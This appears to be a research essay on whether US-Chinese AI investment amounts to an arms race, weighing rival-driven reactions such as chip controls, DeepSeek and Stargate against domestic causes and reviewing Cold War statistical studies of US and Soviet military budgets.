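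Official Chinese documents usually refer to the United States indirectly, with words such as "hegemony" and "self-reliance", so the lack of direct mentions is weak evidence that Chinese leaders were not thinking about it. According to the official report of an April 2025 Politburo session, Xi said that AI was a strategic technology and that China had to "face up to the gaps" in its basic theory and core technology. The United States was ahead in most of those areas. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes the researcher Meicen Sun, who recalls that five years earlier Chinese science officials mainly wanted not to fall "too far behind the US".

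The two sets of motives also overlap, because a more productive economy can support a stronger army. But China would have wanted most of the domestic benefits anyway. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that official ambitions in high technology go back decades, and that this was the first five-year plan since the United States and its partners restricted China's access to advanced chips. The restrictions made self-reliance more urgent.

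### Local excess as an enlarged reaction

Huxiu's columnist argues that domestic causes alone do not explain the idle centers. The central government responded to foreign restrictions by demanding self-reliance in computing. Self-reliance is hard to measure, and a mayor cannot show it to his superiors, so local officials turned the demand into a count of buildings and racks. On this view, the idle centers are part of China's reaction to the United States, which local competition made larger and clumsier but did not cause.

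The effect of local competition on the rival-dependent share of investment depends on what local governments would have done if the central government had felt no American pressure. Suppose the central government wants 100 billion yuan of AI investment, 40 billion of it because of the United States, and local competition adds another 100 billion.

| Without the American challenge, local governments would have | Investment that would disappear | Rival-dependent share |
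|---|---|---|
| Added the same 100 billion, because AI was still an approved industry | 40 billion | 20% |
| Added in proportion to the center's smaller program, so 60 billion | 80 billion | 40% |
| Added nothing, because AI had dropped off the list and they built something else | 140 billion | 70% |

In the last case, the objection is entirely right, and a modest reaction by the central government accounts for most of the spending. In the first case, local governments needed only a reason to build, and productivity and the aging population would have given them one.

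The evidence fits the first two cases better than the last. Cities also rushed into solar panels and electric cars, and 257 of them now want drones and air taxis, so they will pursue industries that have little to do with the United States. Eastern Data, Western Computing began eight months before the broad American chip controls of October 2022, although Washington had already restricted sales to Huawei. AI also serves so many of the party's domestic aims that it would very probably have been an approved industry anyway. But the surge in purchases came in 2024, after both ChatGPT and the controls, so the timing does not show how much of it came from excitement about a new technology and how much from fear of losing access to it.

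The location of the centers is further evidence of domestic causes. Local competition scattered China's scarce chips across dozens of cities, in centers that are hard to combine. A government that wanted the fastest possible answer to American AI would have put them in a few very large clusters. China does have some large clusters, such as the one in Ulanqab, a city in Inner Mongolia with cheap electricity a few hours from Beijing. Ulanqab had about 1.2 gigawatts of data centers online in 2025, and the total is 12.5 gigawatts including planned ones. The companies that the Huxiu column associates with such sites include Alibaba, ByteDance and others that need the capacity.

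## When the rival's moves changed AI spending

Profit, elections and competition among local governments account for much AI spending in both countries, but the rival is the obvious explanation for some decisions that these causes don't account for. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own chipmakers' sales to China, even though this cost them revenue. The Chinese military began to write extensively about AI only after the Pentagon announced that it would use new technology to regain its lead over China and Russia.

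### Why commercial AI can look like an arms buildup

A security dilemma arises when one state's effort to protect itself makes another feel less safe, so the second responds and neither gains. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025), a University of Oxford thesis, extends the idea from weapons, the usual example, to technology with both civilian and military uses. A government that cannot tell whether a rival will use chips for commerce or war has reason to assume the worst. It may then build up its own technology, hold back the rival's, or do both.

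Kot argues that the suspicion depends on the country as well as on the technology. Taiwan's dominance in producing advanced chips troubles Washington much less than China's progress does. A country's civilian technology looks more threatening if the state tightly controls private companies and civilian and military industry are closely connected. American officials think both have become truer of China under Xi Jinping.

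Kot's evidence is the history of American export controls. From 1996, American companies needed no license to sell civilian buyers in China computers more than three times as powerful as those a military buyer could get. That rule made sense only if officials believed they could tell civilian buyers from military ones, and they gradually stopped believing it. In May 2019 the Entity List, a government blacklist for technology exports, included 132 Chinese organizations accused of supporting China's military, and by March 2025 it included 712. Since 2022 the United States has also restricted sales of the most advanced chips to all buyers in China.

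Spending with domestic causes can still provoke a foreign reaction, partly because foreign officials may misread its purpose. When Alibaba builds a data center for its customers, an American official may see computing power that the Chinese army could one day use. The British attaché in 1908 made a similar mistake about a German shipyard that wanted to keep its workers busy. Chinese officials face the same difficulty in judging American AI companies, several of which sell to the Pentagon.

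Kot acknowledges that he relies on a single case. General hostility could explain both the suspicion and the controls. In the 1980s, when both countries opposed the Soviet Union, the United States sold China military equipment and worried much less about who would use American computers. Kot also explains restrictions better than budgets. He accepts that neither country spends an abnormal amount on AI weapons, and he uses "arms race" as a metaphor for a wider competition.

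Showing that the rivalry raised spending requires examining particular decisions. A strict test of timing requires that nobody had decided on the spending before the rival's move, that spending then rose above its earlier trend, and that the decision-makers cited the rival's move as a reason. A loose test requires only that the move came first and that people in the other country connected it with what they did next.

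### The Third Offset

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the effort that officials soon called the Third Offset Strategy. The Pentagon hoped that new technology, especially AI and autonomous machines, would make up for military gains by China and Russia. American planners had first relied on nuclear weapons, and then on stealth and precision-guided weapons, to offset the Soviet Union's larger forces. Robert Work, the deputy secretary who later set up Project Maven, was the strategy's main advocate.

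The Third Offset was a slow reaction, and no single Chinese decision set it off. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin, et al., 2021) traces the strategy to American planners' growing realization that China and Russia had acquired long-range missiles and air defenses while the United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan. These weapons would make it hard for American forces to reach a war in Asia or Europe. When an interviewer asked Work in 2015 why the strategy mattered, he said that planners were already preparing for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2013 and had since added Russia, according to a transcript from the U.S. Department of Defense.

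The Pentagon requested $3.6 billion for the Third Offset strategy in fiscal 2017 and $18 billion over five years, Inside Defense reported. Its total research and development request that year was $72 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017). That was about $2 billion, or 2.8 percent, more than the year before, and less than 1 percent more after inflation. If the $3.6 billion was all research money, at least $1.6 billion of it must have come from other research or from programs that already existed. The strategy therefore changed what the Pentagon spent its research money on more than it changed the total. A few analysts thought it was simply an excuse for a larger defense budget, but if so, it did little to increase the research request.

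Chinese officers and defense researchers paid close attention. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* analyzes 140 Chinese articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022. Very few appeared before 2015, and the number then rose quickly. Ninety mention the United States, and they refer to it more often than to all other countries combined. The Jamestown Foundation found that Chinese academics and officers were considering how to adjust their country's modernization plans. Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, argued in a paper for the Hoover Institution that the American strategy had intensified China's search for new military technology. In October 2017 Xi told the Communist Party's congress that the armed forces should adopt AI faster.

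Nobody outside China knows how much money followed. The Chinese military has been opaque about its AI strategy, according to War on the Rocks, and it publishes no AI budget. The announced defense budget grew by 12.2 percent in 2014, 10.1 percent in 2015, 7.6 percent in 2016 and about 7 percent in 2017. Any reaction must therefore have been a shift toward AI within a budget that was growing more slowly each year. The articles are weak evidence of a change in spending, because many were written by people at military institutes and defense companies that stood to gain from AI funding. China had also supported AI research since the late 1980s. The Third Offset passes the loose test in both countries, but the strict test can't be applied to China without spending figures.

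### AlphaGo and the plan of July 2017

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a Chinese board game. That October the White House published a report on the future of AI and a plan for federal AI research. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the best Chinese player. Two months later China's State Council issued its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

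Two professors who had advised the Chinese government said that the Go defeats played a role in the plan, according to Quartz. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the opening of the plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition" and says that the major developed countries are introducing AI strategies to protect their security, but it does not mention AlphaGo. Some foreign analysts noticed that the Chinese plan resembled the American reports even in its detailed recommendations.

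But Chinese officials had already made AI a priority. They included it in the "Internet Plus" plan of July 2015, which aimed to spread internet technology through the economy. In May 2016, ten weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee and five months before the White House reports, the national planning agency announced a three-year AI program. It covered home appliances, cars, wearable devices and robots, and was meant to bring China level with the rest of the world by 2018, according to Xinhua's *China rolls out three-year program for AI growth* (2016). New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) points out that Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets.

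The 2017 plan was much more ambitious. The State Council wanted the core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030, and it extended the effort to national defense. But these targets were for the industry's size. The State Council gave no total for government spending, so it is impossible to say how much the American reports or AlphaGo added to it.

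There is also a bureaucratic explanation for China's AI plan. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017) attributes the plan to the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and stood to gain a new office to promote AI. Rogier Creemers thought the government was mainly trying to solve problems at home, such as the cost of health care for an aging population. The bureaucratic explanation is compatible with a reaction to the United States, because a ministry that wants a larger role can use alarm about a foreign rival to argue for one.

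AlphaGo is an odd trigger for an arms buildup, since a company built it without a military purpose. South Korea, an American ally, reacted faster than China. Two days after Lee's last game, its government announced 1 trillion won (about $860 million) for AI over five years. China might well have done something similar even if it had been on excellent terms with Washington. AlphaGo's influence is therefore better evidence for Buzan's technological imperative than for action and reaction. The White House reports are a better example of a rival's move, but they came after the 2016 program, so the episode passes only the loose test.

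The next American step also cost little. Kania writes that concern about China's rise in AI influenced calls for an American strategy. In February 2019 President Trump launched the American AI Initiative, ordering federal agencies to give AI priority but providing no new money.

### Chip controls and China's chip funds

On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department began requiring licenses to export advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Officials justified the rule on military grounds, and Kot quotes their argument that Chinese supercomputers had improved the design of nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible."

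China had wanted its own chip industry for years. By 2013 it was spending more on imported chips than on imported oil. In 2014 the government set up a national investment fund for chipmakers, and two larger funds followed.

| National chip fund | Capital (billion yuan) | American restrictions by then |
|---|---|---|
| First, September 2014 | 139 | Older controls on technology with military uses |
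| Second, October 2019 | 204 | Bans on sales to ZTE (2018, later lifted) and Huawei (2019) |
| Third, May 2024 | 344 | Controls on the whole country from October 2022, tightened in October 2023 |

The funds came about five years apart, so China would probably have created a third one in 2024 anyway, but it might have been smaller. The second fund was 47 percent larger than the first. Had the third grown at the same rate, it would have had about 300 billion yuan. The remaining 44 billion, roughly an eighth of the total, could be a response to the 2022 controls. But the second fund may already have been a response to the measures against ZTE and Huawei. If the funds would have stayed at 139 billion yuan, the size of the first, without any American pressure, that pressure accounts for 205 billion yuan of the third fund, or 60 percent. The actual share is probably between an eighth and 60 percent,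 since a growing industry would have attracted more money even without American pressure.

Equipment purchases changed more sharply. Chipmakers in China bought $28 billion of manufacturing equipment in 2022, $37 billion in 2023 and $50 billion in 2024, according to SEMI, the equipment makers' association. Purchases in the rest of the world fell by about 12 percent in 2023, so a global boom cannot explain the Chinese increase. Some of the equipment was for ordinary chips used in cars and appliances, which China would have wanted even without the chip controls. Still, the size and timing of the increase make the controls the best example of action and reaction in this competition.

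Chinese leaders were open about the connection. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries led by the United States of "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression." But a month before the October controls, a party commission that he chairs had already called for a nationwide effort to develop core technologies. Under the strict test, the controls count as a reason for China to spend more on chips, and to do it sooner, but not as the origin of the policy.

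The controls may also hold down some AI spending, as Alibaba's warning to its investors suggests. Their clearest gains therefore went to Chinese chip and equipment makers. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, describes US-Chinese competition as mainly a "latent" arms race over such inputs, rather than a race in ready-to-use weapons.

Two Chinese decisions in 2026 were part of the same chain of reactions. The new five-year plan promised exceptional measures on chips, and the big internet companies reportedly shifted toward Chinese suppliers for 2027. Only the plan's promise is likely to add much spending. In the United States, the Pentagon's 2027 request for autonomous weapons is a poor example of a response to a rival, because its defenders talked more about recent wars than about China.

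### DeepSeek and Stargate

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that came close to OpenAI's best public model on many tests. A week later, Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in American stock market history (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*). Investors had read that DeepSeek trained R1 for less than $6 million, but that figure covered only the final training run of the model R1 was built on. President Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

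The day after DeepSeek released R1, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX to put $500 billion into American AI infrastructure. Stargate was not a response to DeepSeek, as a longer timeline shows.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | Construction begins in Abilene, Texas, later Stargate's first site |
| December 16, 2024 | SoftBank's chief executive promises Trump $100 billion of American investment |
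| January 3, 2025 | Microsoft says it will spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in its financial year |
| January 20 | DeepSeek releases R1 |
| January 21 | Trump announces Stargate |
| January 24 | Meta plans capital expenditure of $60 billion to $65 billion for 2025 |
| January 27 | Nvidia's shares fall |
| February 4 | Alphabet plans $75 billion |
| February 6 | Amazon plans about $100 billion |

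A $500 billion partnership takes time to organize, and workers had already been on the Abilene site for seven months when Stargate was announced. The announced figure is also a poor measure of spending. Dodge and Hochberg wrote in July 2026 that actual investment in Stargate had fallen well short of it, though they say an AI model largely wrote that part of their article.

Meta, Alphabet and Amazon published their plans after R1 appeared, but large companies prepare such budgets over months. Many investors expected DeepSeek to reduce spending, because a company that can train a good model cheaply needs fewer chips. Executives replied that cheaper AI would attract more customers. This commercial argument would apply equally to a cheap American model. The three companies spent $294 billion in 2025, about a quarter more than they had planned in January and February. DeepSeek may have contributed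 to the increase, but the companies raised their plans in steps during the year as demand grew, which fits the commercial explanation better.

The American government responded mainly with restrictions, including the halt to sales of Nvidia's H20 chip that April. Kot cites news reports that new chip restrictions may have been a response to alleged links between DeepSeek's researchers and the Chinese military. His theory would predict this response, since he says that public evidence of such links is limited and that the United States preferred to be "better safe than sorry." Trump ordered a national AI plan on January 23, four days before Nvidia's shares fell, and he had promised during his campaign to replace his predecessor's AI policy. The episode fails the strict test for spending.

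DeepSeek may have had more effect on spending in China. Alibaba announced its three-year investment plan five weeks after DeepSeek released R1. If R1 prompted the decision, Alibaba was reacting to a Chinese company's success.

### Reacting before the rival moves

The strict test has a serious weakness, because a state may also spend now in response to what it expects a rival to do later, which is called an anticipatory reaction. Suppose American planners expect China to have a very large military computing center by 2030. They need four years to build their own, so they start in 2026. China can build faster and starts in 2027. A historian with only the construction dates would conclude that China was reacting to the United States, although the American planners acted because of what they expected China to do. If the American project persuades China to give up, the historian will find an American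 buildup and no Chinese one.

AI gives governments unusually strong reasons to act before they have proof of what a rival is doing. Chip factories and power plants take years to build, and many officials fear that a country that falls behind will stay behind. Hu Xiaofeng, a professor at China's National Defense University, wrote in 2016 that with military AI, "Once we can’t catch up, we may never catch up."

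American officials imposed the October 2022 controls to stop China from building weapons with chips it did not yet have. Chinese chipmakers also had reason to act in advance, by buying foreign equipment before further restrictions took effect. China's share of sales at ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, rose from 8 percent in early 2023 to 46 percent that summer, shortly before Dutch export rules tightened. ASML said that most of the machines filled orders from 2022 or earlier, but the rise may still reflect stockpiling, since some customers could have placed those orders because they expected restrictions.

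Anticipation can explain almost anything, because a government can describe any program as preparation for a future threat, and people who gain from threat inflation have an incentive to do so. Anticipation also undermines statistical tests that look for a delay between one country's spending and the other's. A claim of anticipation is more credible if planners wrote down a specific forecast before deciding and changed spending when the forecast changed. Kennedy's missile program would do badly on the second condition, because it continued after the missile gap had disappeared.

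The Third Offset does better under this standard than under the strict test. Work predicted, according to Breaking Defense, that Russia and China could soon exploit the same commercial AI as the United States, so he did not expect the American advantage to last long. He made this forecast while the Pentagon was still planning its budgets, but there is little evidence that the Pentagon adjusted its AI spending as its estimates of China changed. Its published AI requests barely moved from fiscal 2020 to 2022.

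Expected Chinese progress could even explain part of Stargate. OpenAI said at the launch that the project would secure American leadership in AI, and its executives had worried about Chinese competition long before R1. But the company also promised hundreds of thousands of American jobs in the same announcement, and it already had more demand for computing than it could meet. Showing that expected Chinese progress made the project larger would require internal forecasts in which OpenAI or its investors planned to build less if China fell behind.

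## How the explanations can be tested, and what Cold War tests found

A single program can have several causes, and the people who approved it seldom left a full record of their reasons. So political scientists have also looked for patterns across many years of budgets. They compared US and Soviet military budgets over most of the Cold War and disagreed about whether either one responded to the other.

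### Predictions that separate the explanations

| Explanation | When spending rises | What the money buys | If the rival slows down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-reaction | After the rival builds up, or after news of its plans | Weapons that match or counter the rival's | Spending slows too |
| Domestic structure | When contracts run out, elections approach or budgets come up for renewal | Whatever the services, firms and districts already favor | Spending continues, with new justifications |
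| Technological momentum | When a technology becomes usable, in many countries at about the same time | The newest generation of equipment | Spending continues as long as the technology advances |

Most researchers studied total spending, so the predictions about what the money buys are easy to overlook. Someone who compares two countries' spending on bombers, for example, will miss the reaction if one country responded to the other's bombers by building air defenses. A government can also react by moving money within a fixed budget, as the Pentagon mostly did for the Third Offset.

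A slowdown by the rival may not be a clean test, because governments may respond differently to increases and cuts. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, said of the Soviet Union in 1979 that "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build." The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favors a strong American nuclear force, similarly argues that rivals have not matched American nuclear restraint. If that is right, it counts against a simple action-reaction explanation, but it doesn't prove that the causes were domestic. A cautious government might match every increase and ignore every cut because it expects the rival to start building again. Rattinger (1976), in *Econometrics and Arms Races*, suggested testing for this difference by estimating responses to increases and cuts separately.

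### A regression that compares the causes

Most of the Cold War studies used some form of regression, a statistical method that estimates how closely one quantity follows each of several others when the rest stay the same. A simple version for military spending is

ΔM(t) = a + b × ΔM(t−1) + c × ΔR(t−1) + d × D(t) + u(t)

Here ΔM(t) is the change in a country's military spending this year, and ΔM(t−1) is the change last year. ΔR(t−1) is last year's change in the rival's spending. D(t) stands for conditions at home, such as how far unemployment is above its normal level, and u(t) is the part of ΔM(t) that the other terms don't explain.

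The coefficient b measures how much of last year's increase carries over into this year, which researchers usually interpret as bureaucratic momentum. The coefficient c is the extra spending that follows each extra dollar the rival spends, so a positive c is evidence of action and reaction. If d is positive, the government spends more on the military when unemployment is high. The constant a is the yearly increase when all the other terms are zero. Technological momentum would appear there, but so would anything else that pushed spending up at a steady rate. A regression on one country therefore provides very little evidence about Buzan's third model.

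Suppose a is 2, b is 0.5, c is 0.3 and d is 1, with spending in billions of dollars. Last year the country raised its spending by $10 billion and its rival by $20 billion. Unemployment is two points above normal. This year's predicted increase is 2 + 5 + 6 + 2 = $15 billion. If the rival had not raised its spending, the prediction would be $9 billion.

Half of that $6 billion carries over into the next year's increase, adding $3 billion, then half of that carries over into the year after, adding $1.5 billion, and so on. The rival's move eventually raises the annual budget by $12 billion in all. The regression attributes everything after the first year to momentum, although it began as a reaction to the rival. Researchers who read b as the domestic share and c as the foreign share will therefore underestimate the rival's effect.

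### Studies that found no race

The British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson wrote the first well-known equations of this kind. He assumed that each country arms in response to the other's weapons and holds back because of the cost of its own. He thought that military budgets before 1914 confirmed this, but Rattinger later argued that the same figures contradict it. In 1975 David Wagner, Ronald Perkins and Rein Taagepera found that steady yearly growth explained the budgets in Richardson's data for the years before the Second World War as well as an arms race did.

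The most striking negative result came from *Deterrence and the Arms Race* (1980). Kugler, Organski and Fox studied only the spending that should have been most sensitive to the rival, on missiles, bombers and submarines for an all-out nuclear war. They used inflation-adjusted figures for 1952 to 1976 from declassified American intelligence. For each country, they estimated how each year's spending depended on its own spending the year before and on the rival's spending.

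| Country | Effect of $1 more in its own spending the year before | Effect of $1 more in the rival's spending | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | +$0.64 | −$0.35 | 72% |
| Soviet Union | +$0.93 | −$0.06 | 95% |

In an arms race, the numbers in the third column should be positive. The Soviet one is too small to distinguish from zero. The American one is negative, so the United States appears to have spent less when the Soviet Union spent more. Kugler and colleagues tried delays of up to five years, and the longer delays fitted the data even worse. They also found that American spending on these weapons was very high during the Korean War and low during the Vietnam War, and that it fell after the Cuban missile crisis. They concluded that the two countries were hardly competing.

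They checked this by comparing how much of its defense budget each country gave to these weapons.

| Period | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1951–55 | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| 1956–60 | 17.7% | 6.6% |
| 1961–65 | 13.4% | 13.2% |
| 1966–70 | 5.9% | 12.4% |
| 1971–75 | 6.8% | 12.7% |

Kugler and colleagues saw two countries moving in opposite directions, but a country that started far behind and spent fifteen years catching up would produce similar figures. The Soviet Union may have been reacting to the size of the American arsenal, more slowly than a five-year limit allows, while the United States eased off because it already had the arsenal it wanted. Kugler and colleagues accepted that the United States might have waited to compete until its lead was gone, though they wondered why a bitter enemy would give it up.

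They also left out spending on defense against nuclear attack, so their data could not show some of the ways each side reacted to the other. The Soviet Union spent heavily on fighters and anti-aircraft missiles to stop American bombers, and the United States developed MIRVs partly because of Soviet missile defenses.

Kugler and colleagues also counted much more than lobbying and bureaucratic politics as "internal" causes. They included the replacement of worn-out weapons, which they assumed happens within fifteen to twenty years. They roughly estimated that replacement accounted for about four-fifths of the internal pressure in the Soviet Union and all of it in the United States. But a government may replace an old missile because its rival still has missiles, so counting the replacement as a purely domestic decision is misleading.

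Other researchers reached similar conclusions with different data. Majeski and Jones (1981), in *Arms Race Modeling*, examined twelve pairs of countries commonly described as arms racing. In most pairs, knowing one country's past spending did not improve a forecast of the other's. Nincic and Cusack's electoral model fitted American spending without any Soviet term. Marra (1984), in *A Cybernetic Model of the U.S. Defense Expenditure Policy-Making Process*, described a growing consensus that the United States did not react to Soviet military spending. He found this hard to believe because American defense secretaries kept telling Congress that they were reacting to it.

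### Studies that found a reaction

Charles Ostrom, a political scientist at Michigan State University, first compared an arms race model with a model of steady budget growth, using total American and Soviet defense spending. Neither did better than a random model. His reactive linkage model of 1978 combined the two ideas. In this model, the armed services request money in response to the Soviet spending they expect, the president revises the request, Congress revises the president's figure, and the Pentagon decides how much to spend in a given year. Ostrom estimated a separate equation for each step with data from 1954 to 1973, and together the equations reproduced the budgets of those years very closely.

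The reactive linkage model includes the influence of both a rival and a bureaucracy. A Soviet increase can start the process, while domestic politics affects how much of their request the services get. Marra reports that Democratic presidents cut the services' requests more deeply than Republicans did, and that public opposition to military spending lowered both the original request and the amount Congress approved.

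Marra, Ostrom's doctoral student, thought many of the negative results came from studying the level of spending instead of the change. If a budget goes from $100 billion to $105 billion, last year's total accounts for most of this year's, whatever caused the extra $5 billion, so a regression on levels will make momentum look overwhelming. Marra studied yearly changes from 1947 to 1980 and concluded that American decision-makers responded to events abroad as well as at home. But his measure of Soviet spending had a clear effect only at the last of the four steps, which made little sense because the Pentagon has the least freedom there. He blamed the measure and suggested replacing it with an index of what American planners believed about the Soviet threat.

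The Soviet government published a single, implausibly low figure for its military spending, so the Central Intelligence Agency made its own estimate by counting Soviet weapons and troops and working out what they would cost. In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate in rubles, mainly because it had underestimated Soviet prices. The Soviet Union had no more weapons than before the revision, but it looked more committed to military power than Americans had thought. A researcher who uses the corrected figures for earlier years is therefore testing whether officials reacted to information they did not yet have.

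Ostrom and Marra (1986), in *U.S. Defense Spending and the Soviet Estimate*, therefore built a new measure of Soviet spending, meant to reflect American officials' estimates at the time, and put it into a model of the budget process that also included public opinion. With this measure, they found that the United States clearly reacted to estimated Soviet spending, and they held this reaction directly responsible for a very substantial part of the increase in American military spending after 1978.

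The Soviet buildup had already slowed by then. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, American intelligence agencies later agreed that the cost of Soviet weapons purchases had grown by only about 1 percent a year from 1975 to 1981. The CIA did not recognize much of this slowdown until about 1983, when the American buildup was well under way, so the United States was responding to outdated beliefs about the Soviet buildup. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the change was obvious, and American weapons spending fell sharply. Both episodes fit the idea that governments react to what they believe about a rival.

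Official estimates create another problem, because officials who want a larger budget may influence them. For 1982 to 1984, the CIA put the growth in Soviet weapons purchases at about 1 percent a year, while the Defense Intelligence Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, put it at 3 to 4 percent. The Los Angeles Times pointed out that the DIA's analysts reported to the people who bought American weapons. The two agencies also counted different things, so the gap does not prove threat inflation. Still, if budgets rise along with official estimates, the estimates may partly serve to justify the budgets. Ostrom and Marra also turned to their new measure after the usual ones had failed to produce the expected result, and choosing a measure this way gives researchers some freedom to find what they are looking for. The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 would also have raised American spending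 under almost any estimate.

*Public Opinion and the Common Defense* (Hartley and Russett 1992) also found that American military spending reacted to Soviet spending. Changes in American public opinion consistently affected changes in military spending, but Soviet spending and the gap between the two countries' budgets mattered more, and the federal deficit mattered less. The study also tested whether the government systematically manipulated public opinion about military spending and found no evidence that it did.

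### Why the results did not settle the matter

Even with perfect data, a reaction can look like momentum. Suppose a government always wants to spend exactly as much as its rival spent last year, but factories and training take time, so it closes only a fifth of the gap each year. Its spending follows the rule

M(t) = 0.8 × M(t−1) + 0.2 × R(t−1)

If the rival spends $100 billion every year and the government starts at $50 billion, it will spend $60 billion the next year, then $68 billion, then about $74 billion. A researcher who estimated this equation would find that the country's own past spending counts four times as much as the rival's. Yet the rival's spending alone determines the level that the country's spending eventually reaches. Rattinger derived a general version of this rule, so a large coefficient on past spending is weak evidence for a domestic cause. Kugler's results still count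 against the arms race explanation, however, because their coefficients for the rival were negative.

Influences that the researcher leaves out can also make momentum look stronger than it is. A foreign crisis often keeps spending high for several years. If the regression does not include the crisis, it attributes the second year's high spending to the first year's. Rattinger gives a formula for the error in the simplest case, where past spending is the only explanation in the equation:

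estimated b = (b + p) / (1 + p × b)

The number p measures how strongly the left-out influences persist from one year to the next. If the true b is 0.5 and p is also 0.5, the estimate will be 1 / 1.25 = 0.8, even with unlimited data. Adding other explanations to the equation greatly reduces the error.

The order of the analysis can also decide the result. In *Armaments, Detente, and Bureaucracy*, Rattinger (1975) studied the European members of NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. He first estimated how fast each country's military budget would grow from bureaucratic momentum alone, then treated departures from that path as possible reactions. If one alliance's spending grew by 4 percent every year and a member of the other alliance matched it exactly, this method would attribute all of that member's growth to momentum, because there would be no departures to explain.

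Separating the causes requires years in which they moved in different directions, and the Cold War had few. Marra found that the other influences in his model could predict 74 percent of the variation in his measure of Soviet spending. When influences move together that closely, the data contain little information about their separate effects, and a small change in the data can shift the estimated effect from one influence to another. Longer series would help, but the nuclear rivalry produced only about forty annual budgets.

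John Williams and Michael McGinnis argued in the late 1980s that these tests could miss anticipatory reactions, because most of them looked for a delayed response. If American planners correctly expect the Soviet Union to add $10 billion next year, they can include their response in this year's budget. When the Soviet increase arrives, they have no reason to respond again. Only surprises would then produce a visible response, and last year's Soviet budget would contain few. A regression could therefore find no delayed reaction whether the rivals ignored each other or watched each other very closely.

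McGinnis and Williams (1989) tested this idea in *Change and Stability in Superpower Rivalry*. They predicted each country's military spending, the hostility between the two countries and the size of the American economy from the past values of all these quantities, then traced how an unexpected change in one affected the others. The results were consistent with two governments that formed sensible expectations of each other. After an unexpected change, military spending in both countries moved in cycles, and the American cycle was shorter. The two budgets could therefore move in opposite directions for years, as they do in Kugler's figures, even though the countries were reacting to each other.

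This is a good reason to distrust the negative studies, but it is weaker evidence that the two countries were reacting to each other, because they could also appear well coordinated if both were responding to the same outside events. McGinnis (1991), in *Richardson, Rationality, and Restrictive Models of Arms Races*, warned against reading statistical tests literally, especially on the relative weight of foreign and domestic causes. A decade later, McGinnis and Williams, in *Compound Dilemmas*, still thought that arms race models often failed to explain how the United States responded to Soviet actions.

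The Cold War studies suggest that the previous year's budget was the best single predictor of the current year's, and that American officials probably also responded to what they believed the Soviet Union was doing. None of the studies gives a reliable percentage for either cause. Better statistics alone probably would not have produced one, because McNamara and his successors could give both foreign and domestic reasons for the same missile.

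### Applying the tests to AI

There are far fewer years of data on AI than on nuclear weapons. A complete series of the Pentagon's AI requests from fiscal 2020 to fiscal 2027 would contain eight figures, which give seven yearly changes, only six of which can be compared with a previous change. Rattinger points out that a regression with six observations and four explanatory variables has to account for more than 99 percent of the variation to pass the usual significance test. A poor theory could fit almost that well by chance.

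Companies report their capital expenditure every quarter, so there are 31 figures for each company from the start of 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, more than the 25 that Kugler and colleagues had for each country. But the 31 figures all follow the same steep upward trend, so they contain much less information than 31 independent observations would.

| Year | Country A ($ billion) | Country B ($ billion) |
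|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 |
| 2 | 160 | 30 |
| 3 | 256 | 45 |
| 4 | 410 | 68 |
| 5 | 655 | 101 |

If country A's spending grows by 60 percent a year and country B's by 50 percent, the correlation between them is 0.999 (1 is a perfect match), even if neither country reacts to the other. Marra's remedy of studying yearly changes does not help here, because the changes also grow every year. Comparing percentage growth does not help either, because it is constant in both countries and there is no variation to explain. A chart of American and Chinese AI investment rising together is therefore almost no evidence of an arms race.

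Who does the spending matters more. Ostrom could model the American military budget as a sequence of four decisions by known institutions. Private AI spending comes from many companies, each with competitors at home. A regression of Amazon's spending on Alibaba's would also have to include Microsoft's and Google's. If it left them out, and all four companies were responding to the same growth in demand, Alibaba's spending would seem to be driving Amazon's.

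Chinese companies may also spend less when American companies buy up scarce chips or Washington blocks exports, so the coefficient for the rival could be negative even if Chinese leaders badly wanted to catch up. Kugler and colleagues would have read a negative coefficient as a sign that the countries were not competing.

Some lessons of the Cold War studies still apply to AI. Researchers should measure what decision-makers believed about the rival at the time, which may be easier for AI because companies and officials discuss Chinese models in public within days of their release. The accounts of listed companies are far more reliable than the CIA's estimates of Soviet budgets, though ByteDance's accounts and the Chinese military's AI spending remain hidden. It follows from McGinnis and Williams's argument that surprises are more informative than trends, which is a reason to study episodes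 such as the chip controls or DeepSeek's R1 one at a time.

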